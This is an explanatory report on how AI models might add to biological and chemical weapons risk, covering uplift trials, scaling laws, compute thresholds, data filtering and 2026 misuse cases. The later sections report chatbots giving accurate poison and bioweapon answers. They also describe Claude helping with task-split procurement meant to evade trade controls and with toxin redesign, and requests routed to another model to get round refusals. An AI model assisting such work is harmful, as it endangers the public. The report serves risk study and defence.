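Neither of the February trials had a rule for how much uplift is too much, but Amazon needed one to decide whether to release its Nova 2.0 Lite model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of nearly 800 participants run by the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The study found that the model was below Amazon's overall threshold for CBRN weapons, but that it improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological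 attacks. Amazon responded with extra filters and monitoring.

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys explain such a rule in detail. They applied it to an unnamed model before release, using plans from 527 teams or individuals. Their study may well be the Nova study, since the companies and the main finding match, but the participant counts differ.

Some participants in their trial wrote a plan with only the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Others worked for only one day, with or without the model. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model scored each stage on criteria including accuracy, completeness and likely success.

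The model counts as providing "material uplift" if at least one of these scores improves by a statistically significant amount that is also at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The researchers also checked whether experts rated at least 10% of plans as showing expert-level instruction, and whether the average chance of success was high enough to count as reliable.

| Type of attack | Material uplift | Plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' average estimate of success | Level that counts as reliable |
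|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | no | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | no | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (obtaining and moving material only) | no | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Setting a rule in advance is an improvement because it stops a company from seeing an awkward result and then arguing that it doesn't matter. But the levels in the last column are based on past plots, which has odd effects. Attackers used the chemical in 214 of 387 chemical plots, so the level for chemical weapons is 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots got that far, so the level there is 7%. A plan with a 23% chance of success counts as alarming if it is radiological but acceptable if it is biological, although a biological attack could kill far more people.

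The rule for material uplift is also demanding, because it requires two kinds of improvement to pass two tests each. This reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real effect. For weapons that could kill on a nuclear scale, that is probably the wrong trade, because missing a real effect would do more harm than a false alarm.

The lack of uplift for biology may be partly due to the model tested. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the virology troubleshooting test. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

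### Why plans improve more than laboratory work

Models have generally helped people more with written tasks than with practical ones, though not in every trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that they help more with digital work than with physical work. Professional scientists also use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

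A grader can give partial credit, so a plan with nine good steps and one fatal mistake may score 90%, but an experiment with the same mistake fails. Models are also good at producing fluent, complete-looking text, and a novice often can't tell when it is wrong. Joe Torres, one of the scientists who ran the Active Site trial, told a reporter that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Over the weeks of the trial, participants who had models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

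Some of what participants needed was also easier to see than to read. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. And 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, so they didn't use one of a model's main advantages over a search engine.

A large uplift in written trials does not contradict a negligible one in laboratory trials. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of amateurs can produce a sound plan and 1% of those can carry it out, so 0.2% succeed overall. A model that raises the first figure to 60% but leaves the second unchanged would raise the overall success rate to 0.6%. A written trial would show a threefold uplift, but a laboratory trial would need several thousand participants to reliably detect the difference of 4 people in 1,000.

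Marginal risk depends on the gap of 4 in 1,000, not on the threefold ratio. A threefold improvement in planning matters a great deal if many people can do the practical work, but very little if almost nobody can. This is why people keep debating tacit knowledge even when everyone agrees about the written trials.

### Models since mid-2025

A null result from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about a model released in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst case. How far the result applies to newer models depends on whether participants failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models gave poor advice, since newer models can improve only the advice.

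Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to answer this question in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by rereading the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task in which people had to choose the right components and method, which is mostly analysis, before doing the practical work. Of the 60 people who had models and requested materials, the original trial recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. But many requested several possibilities and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right components and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

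That makes the practical part look easier. A success rate of 12 out of 56 would suggest that poor hands-on skill stopped most people, but 12 out of 29 is 41%, which is high for beginners. If a better model had steered all 60 people to the right choices and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the task instead of 12.

The figure of 25 is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case the others would have done worse than 41%. The figure also covers only one task. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle badly written questions better. Both findings suggest that repeating the trial would show more uplift, although only a repeat could confirm it.

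Practical laboratory work has not become easy for models either. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A novice would most need help interpreting confusing results like these. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes where models still fall short.

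Nearly all the larger trials also tested novices, who may not be the most worrying group. A trained biologist already has much of the tacit knowledge, can recognise a bad answer, and may lack only expertise in a neighbouring speciality. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written virology task with one of its newer models, against 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Because each biologist starts much closer to success, a model could add more risk through a small number of them than through millions of novices, and a trial that recruits only novices would not measure that risk.

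Even a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't raise the risk of an attack by the same proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense because skill is one obstacle among several, and some outbreaks would come from people who didn't need a chatbot, including scientists who had an accident.

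Some of the newest trials don't use a search engine as the comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by an AI developer, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. One group used Reflection's Beam model and the other used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. This is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam would increase the risk when Kimi K3 is already available, but it can't show how much either model adds to an ordinary web search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. There seem to be no reported results yet from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models.

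## Why do dangerous capabilities grow as models get larger?

A phone has the features its maker designed, such as a camera, and an export official could start assessing what it can do by reading the parts list. A general-purpose model has no such list. Its developer trains it to predict text, then tests it for abilities the developer may not have planned, such as writing a sonnet or explaining why a cell culture died.

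During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model through an enormous amount of text divided into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Knowing some virology makes it easier to predict the next word of a virology paper, so a model that gets better at prediction tends to learn virology, along with subjects such as cooking and contract law.

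Developers do influence what a model learns. Reflection deliberately kept scientific, mathematical and programming material in the training text for its Beam model, presumably because customers want a model that is good at those subjects. But deciding to include biology papers is much less specific than deciding to add a camera to a device, because the developer can't tell from that decision which biology questions the finished model will be able to answer.

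### A formula for the gains from scale

Before developers train a model, they can predict quite well how good it will be overall at predicting the next token. They measure this with the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes at the AI company DeepMind and fitted a formula to the results:

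L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.
- A and α set how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how fast that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for having too little training text.

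The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues also built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The second model would need about a hundred times as much computing power as the first to reduce the loss by about 6%. The reduction is small because most of the loss is a part that no model can remove. The rest halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12.

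The exact numbers are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted it badly. The original paper's constants were rounded too much, and the software that fitted them had stopped too early. The revised constants give losses of about 1.97 and 1.89 for the same two models and a higher floor of about 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement. In both versions, loss falls smoothly, by smaller and smaller amounts, as developers add parameters and text.

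### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model's abilities can change a lot when its loss changes only slightly. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 14% each time, and a loss of 1.81 to about 16%. This difference compounds with each token, so the better model would give a typical 100-token passage a probability hundreds of thousands of times as high.

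The gains from scale are also uneven. Even a small model can learn that "the United" is often followed by "States", so further improvement has to come from harder tokens, such as the result of a calculation or the name of the enzyme a procedure needs. These are a small share of all tokens, but they contain the information people ask a chatbot for.

Chinchilla is a real example. DeepMind trained it with about as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but only about a quarter as much training text. The formula predicts that their losses differ by only about 0.05. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on an exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in college biology (79.9% versus 70.8%) and virology (53.6% versus 47.0%), but worse in college mathematics (32% versus 37%).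 DeepMind could not have used the formula to predict which subjects would improve.

Chinchilla was also the smaller of the two models, so "larger" is a slightly misleading word for what makes models more capable. Parameters, training text and computing power all contribute, and a developer can waste one of them by using too little of another.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 researchers led by Jason Wei of Google collected dozens of tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities "emergent". If dangerous abilities emerge in the same way, a developer could test a small version of a model and find no sign of dangerous abilities that the full-sized version will have.

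Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum will miss gradual improvement. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at every step:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
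|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model that improved steadily from one row to the next would seem useless for a long time and then seem to learn the task quickly.

All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the jumps in capability. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone making a weapon also has to get every step right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A developer who measures each step separately has a better chance of seeing a jump coming.

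Scoring may not fully explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. It is unclear how many abilities follow this pattern. Developers can forecast a model's loss much more accurately than its abilities, which is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities after training.

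### Dangerous knowledge and general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that are better in general also know more about weapons. It combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in areas such as reading, mathematics and common sense, into one general score for each of 26 chatbot models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The paper then compared the general scores with results on a range of safety tests, including tests of weapons-related knowledge. Models with higher general scores tended to know more about weapons, which those tests count as less safe.

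That result is mostly of historical interest, because every model in the study is long out of date. It also can't show why the two kinds of knowledge rose together. All the models learned from broadly similar text, so they may have known hazardous biology only because nobody had removed it from that text.

Early tests of hazardous knowledge were also fairly crude. The widely used WMDP-Bio asks multiple-choice questions about harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

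Models have outscored experts even on some of the newer, harder tests. On the virology troubleshooting test described in the previous section, the best models as of May 2026 scored more than twice as high as experts who could use the internet. Specialists with doctorates wrote and reviewed the 200 questions in the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model has to choose all the correct ones and no others. According to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a score of 33% is higher than the median expert's score on questions matched to their own expertise.

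Reflection gave this test to Beam and 12 other open-weight models in 2026, and all 13 scored above the 33% mark. Scores ranged from 43.2% to Kimi K3's 59.3%, and Beam scored 48.5%. Kimi K3's score was about ten points higher than the best model's on a similar test in the computer-based trial of novices described earlier.

These scores slightly exaggerate the gap between models and experts, just as all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates jumps, because getting a question right requires judging every statement in it correctly. If every question had six statements, someone who judged 83% of statements correctly would get about a third of the questions right, while someone who judged 90% correctly would get just over half. Reflection also cautions that the scores don't establish whether a model can complete laboratory work or improve a person's performance at it.

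### Computing power as a legal threshold

A legislature that wants to regulate the most dangerous models has a problem, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it exists. Computing power is easier. A developer chooses N and D before training starts, and can then estimate the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining will take:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Training Chinchilla therefore took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

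California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's total. A trillion-parameter model would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26). That is a realistic amount of text for a model that big. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a trillion-parameter model should ideally train on about 21 trillion tokens, although nobody was using nearly that much at the time.

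The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold was meant to cover small specialised models that might be dangerous in biology even if they could not hold a conversation.

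A threshold measured in computing operations works well if ability reliably rises and falls with computing power. This connection has been weakening for three main reasons.

Developers have learned to train better models with the same computing power. A regulator who counted operations would have seen almost no difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla was clearly better. Better training text and model design have the same effect. Each improvement lets a developer reach a given level of ability further below the computing threshold.

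Models also do more of their work after training. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. That reasoning uses computing power every time someone asks a question, and a rule about training compute doesn't cover it. When Reflection tested models on biology, it set them to their highest reasoning effort and let them write up to 65,536 tokens per question, more than 100 times the length of a 500-token answer. The same model can therefore be much more capable for a user willing to wait and pay.

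Finally, smaller models catch up to larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, so it may prefer a smaller one trained for longer. Reflection's Beam model has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any given token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 for each of those 23 billion parameters.

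By the same formula, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, using about 10,500 of Nvidia's most powerful chips. SB 53 counts this later training too, so the total could be much closer to the threshold. Even so, efficient pretraining would be an odd reason to ignore a model that beats most experts on a molecular biology test.

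The old export limits on fast computers came to cover harmless machines, and a threshold on training compute could similarly cover ordinary models. It could also miss increasingly capable models as developers learn to do more with the same computing power. It is still a reasonable first filter, because a company can know before training whether the law will apply. The law could then rely on tests of the finished model to determine how much concern it warrants.

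### Can developers filter the danger out?

People who worry about models often claim that their dangerous capabilities can't be separated from their useful ones. Developers can test a version of this claim by removing dangerous material from the training text and checking whether the model also gets worse at useful things.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents that contained several terms related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a later one. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions used as harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology when they weren't shown the possible answers. They showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. Filtering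 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

So the strong version of the claim is wrong, at least for weak models like these. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, barely above what someone could get by picking the longest answer. Filtering might weaken a frontier model's other abilities more, because its different kinds of knowledge depend on each other in more complicated ways.

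The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the passage hardly needs the model. That argument is good for simple facts but weaker for troubleshooting, where a model that reads scientific papers well can help even if its training didn't cover the topic.

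Two later studies suggest that filtering training data works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they could cut a medical phrase from a news story and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was only about a 30th. Both methods set larger models back further.

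The medical answers that the filtered model still gave were often nonsense. One began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Its biology scores fell slightly, and its scores in unrelated subjects didn't change. The filtered model was easier to train to refuse medical questions, which is a little surprising, since some researchers had feared that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

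Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tried the same thing with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The largest had 3 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^21 operations, well under even the lowest of the legal thresholds. The researchers removed proteins from viruses and then measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect. This table shows how much the score improved between the smallest model and the largest:

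| | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

Models trained without viral data kept almost all of the normal improvement on other proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. This is some of the best evidence that dangerous abilities don't have to grow along with useful ones. But most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, so the filter was much less thorough than the averages suggest.

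Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability at modest cost. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering holds up much better than safeguards added after training, but acknowledge that the resistance they measured is not very large in absolute terms. This matters most for open-weight models, since a company that keeps its weights private can decide what further training its customers may do.

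These studies' definition of success is also a problem, because a protein model that lacks information about viruses is less useful for designing vaccines as well as for planning attacks. The experiments show that a developer can separate virology from the rest of biology, but not that it can separate the harmful part of virology from the helpful part.

Refusals run into the same difficulty. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of when models refuse biology questions, describes developers as either blocking broad areas of biology, which hinders legitimate research, or allowing more and letting through some information that would help with misuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) suggests leaving the hazardous sentences in the training text but putting a marker in front of each one, so that the model can keep the knowledge for legitimate science and still learn which material to be careful with. This avoids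 damaging the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the model too.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already do some basic filtering. This filtering isn't always aimed at weapons. Reflection describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual material from Beam's training text, and says that filters for particular harms will come later. A developer has to choose its filters before pretraining, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. If tests on the finished model show that the filters missed something important, the developer has to pay for pretraining again to apply better ones.

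## Why does it matter that anyone can use one model for almost anything?

A chatbot with dangerous knowledge contributes to deliberate harm only when someone who wants to do harm uses it. Thousands of scientists already know a great deal about dangerous viruses, and hardly any have ever attacked anyone. A popular chatbot makes some of that knowledge available to a much larger and more varied group, including the few people who want to kill as many others as possible.

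### The argument from ability and motive

Causing mass death on purpose takes both the ability and the motive, and people with one have rarely had the other. A technology that gave nearly everyone the ability would therefore make the world more dangerous even if it made nobody more violent.

Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made an early version of this argument in his Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*. He pointed out that a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to need large programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to remove these obstacles, so that knowledge alone would be enough for what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". One of his examples was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people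 over 17 years. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, a scenario he called "easy nukes". His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes how it governs itself (quoted in full in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*). In his view, governments currently can't reliably stop crimes before they happen or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary enormously. A few people, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would "act in ways that destroy civilization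 even at high cost to themselves" (quoted in another forum post, *Civilizational vulnerabilities*).

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to Bostrom's idea in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, before Bostrom's paper was formally published. He doubted that technology was moving towards easy mass destruction, and warned against relying too much on stronger government to prevent it.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that disaster becomes extremely likely. No existing chatbot comes close to that. But a developer can worry about misuse without believing Bostrom's hypothesis, as long as it believes its product could noticeably raise a small chance of a very large number of deaths.

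Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied Joy's argument to AI, including products like his own, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He added that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, so that people with one are less likely than average to have the other. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a trained virologist.

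### Does the argument fit past attacks?

Very few attacks are available to test the argument against. Amodei discusses the sect Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the Rajneeshee cult, which contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants.

| Attack | Apparent aim | Relevant skill | Deaths |
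|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshee cult, 1984 | making voters too ill to vote | a laboratory where members grew salmonella | none |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo subway, 1995 | mass death | trained scientists and plenty of money | 14 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | unclear | expert, if the FBI identified the right man | 5 |

The case of Aum Shinrikyo supports the claim that people who want to cause mass death are rarely able to. The sect used the nerve agent sarin in its subway attack, but its attempts with biological weapons killed nobody. However, the case weakens the idea that education and a promising career make people unlikely to attempt such harm, since several of the scientists who worked on the sect's weapons had studied at good universities. The sect also had laboratories, staff and years to work, so patient expert advice might have helped it more than it would help a loner without these resources.

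The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, sent the anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, Ivins had the expertise to attempt something far worse. But some of the letters named anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that he wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

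So the historical record roughly fits the argument, although three attacks are too few to establish much. The record also omits anyone who considered an attack and gave up, so it can't show whether lack of skill or lack of determination stopped most people.

Amodei says the best objection to his view is that violent people may not carry out a biological attack even if they are able to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, can't easily target particular people, and offers none of the military-style fantasy that attracts many killers. It might also take months of careful work. Amodei replies that some terrorists are very patient, including the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and that the motive has to appear only once. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

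### An illustrative calculation

The argument depends on numbers that nobody has measured, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, wants to commit mass murder. Suppose also that each has a one in a million chance of success without the chatbot and one in ten thousand with it, and that a successful attack kills a million people.

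- Without the chatbot: 120 × 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 120 expected deaths
- With the chatbot: 120 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 12,000 expected deaths

These figures are averages. With the chatbot, the chance that at least one person succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^120, or about 1.2%. In the other 98.8% of cases nobody dies, so a company that had done nothing about the risk would seem to have made a sensible decision.

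The hundredfold rise comes entirely from the chance of success, because nothing else in the example changes. But the size of the result depends just as much on the other inputs, since the formula multiplies them all together. This table changes one input at a time and shows the extra deaths that the chatbot causes, which are about 11,900 in the original example:

| Input | Low value | Extra deaths | High value | Extra deaths |
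|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want to commit mass murder | 1 in a billion | about 120 | 1 in a million | about 120,000 |
| Chance of success with the chatbot | 2 in a million | 120 | 1 in 1,000 | about 120,000 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | about 12 | 10 million | about 120,000 |

The chatbot causes about 0.001 extra deaths with all three low values and about 12 million with all three high values. The calculation therefore can't show whether the risk is trivial or enormous, and any single result mostly reflects the assumptions of the person quoting it.

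A company knows its number of users fairly well, but none of the other inputs. Surveys are unlikely to reveal how many people want to commit mass murder. Trials of uplift measure parts of the work, and the results of the largest laboratory trial were compatible with no effect. The hundredfold increase in the example is much larger than anything developers have reported. Amodei writes that Anthropic's models of mid-2025 may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the example, a tripling would mean 240 extra deaths instead of 11,900, though newer models are more capable.

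The absence of such an attack so far is also weak evidence about how hard one is. At the same rate of murderous intent, one person in 10 million, a world of 8 billion people would have 800 people with that intent. Even if each had a one in ten thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be only about 8%.

The example also assumes that all 120 people are equally skilled, while the argument from ability and motive depends on how they differ. Suppose 119 are novices with the chances given above, and one is a biologist whose chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The novices then account for about 11% of the expected deaths without the chatbot and about 54% with it. This shift is what it would mean in practice for AI to break the correlation between ability and motive. The biologist still accounts for the other 46%, so a developer that guarded only against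 novices would leave nearly half the danger in place.

### Why a general tool is hard to restrict

The limit on GPS receivers used speed and height, but a chatbot's developer has nothing comparable to measure. A nursing student, a crime novelist and a poisoner can all ask the same question about how a toxin affects the body, and the correct answer is the same for all of them.

A developer can look for signs of intent in the rest of the conversation, but this mainly catches careless people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes openly stated malice as a sign that a user isn't very sophisticated. More capable users present their work as ordinary research, and some may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed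 they were doing basic or defensive science.

Because attackers are so rare, even a classifier that is very accurate by ordinary standards would also flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it correctly flags 99% of would-be mass murderers and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among 1.2 billion users, it would flag about 119 attackers and 1.2 million innocent people. Staff who investigated the flagged accounts would find about one attacker in every 10,000.

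Someone can also split a harmful project into harmless tasks. One Claude user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was buying dual-use goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The user asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for prices and prepare tender documents. Each request seemed "individually mundane" to Anthropic, and most would be normal work for any purchasing department.

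The same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases to a director as a way around European trade controls. A general tool gives its developer one advantage here, because someone who uses a single product for every part of a project may leave a record of the whole project with one company. A library or a laboratory supplier would usually see only a small part.

That advantage disappears if the user spreads the work across several products. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Neither company could see the whole project in its own records, and the stricter company's refusals mostly changed which model did the work.

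Blocking a whole subject would remove the need to judge intent, but it would also shut out legitimate researchers. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting gives up some of the open access that makes a chatbot a consumer product.

### What developers saw in 2026

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised for Gizmodo in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's sources. Some of the instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow.

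The Journal also described disagreements inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI rated its GPT-5 model as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. Herald Corp's *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* relays the Journal's finding that most chatbots, including Claude and Google's Gemini, were also vulnerable.

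OpenAI banned the users but didn't report them to the police, and no federal law required it to. It told the Journal that it reports threats it considers credible. Its decision not to report these users suggests that it didn't think they were about to attack anyone, although outsiders can't check that judgement.

The number of users is hard to interpret. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users in 2025, so a few hundred people would be around one in a million of them. That is higher than the one in ten million in the calculation above, but some may have had no wish to kill, such as curious teenagers, writers, or people testing the product's limits. A careful attacker, meanwhile, might never have asked so directly. OpenAI also told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. A poisoner can seriously endanger a family or a workplace, but few poisons could cause deaths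 on a nuclear scale.

An accurate answer also isn't enough to make a weapon. The New York Times published a similar investigation, in which scientists showed what chatbots had told them. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* includes the usual caution from other scientists that making a weapon also takes practical skill and equipment. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers replied that many of the tests had used older models and that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person could do. The second claim is a little hard to reconcile with the rating OpenAI first gave GPT-5.

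Anthropic's report, published in September 2026, has much more detail about what users did. It describes five biological research projects and what happened when the researchers used Claude:

| Subject | What Claude did | What the biological classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | edited later research documents | blocked the original grant application |
| Avian influenza | helped plan experiments and analyse data | confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
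| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | did not block it |
| Venoms | helped build a collection of toxins and a system for designing new ones | mostly allowed it |
| Bacterial and viral toxins | helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | mostly allowed it |

Anthropic banned the accounts it connected with these projects, but its safeguards were less effective than headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) suggest. In three of the five cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but the users were experienced scientists working on something else. In the chikungunya case, the people running the platform that gave the researchers access returned within days of the ban.

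Nobody has shown that any of the researchers wanted to make a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they did. It withheld their names partly because identifying them could put them in danger. Anthropic was suspicious of the chikungunya project because the work was to take place at a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

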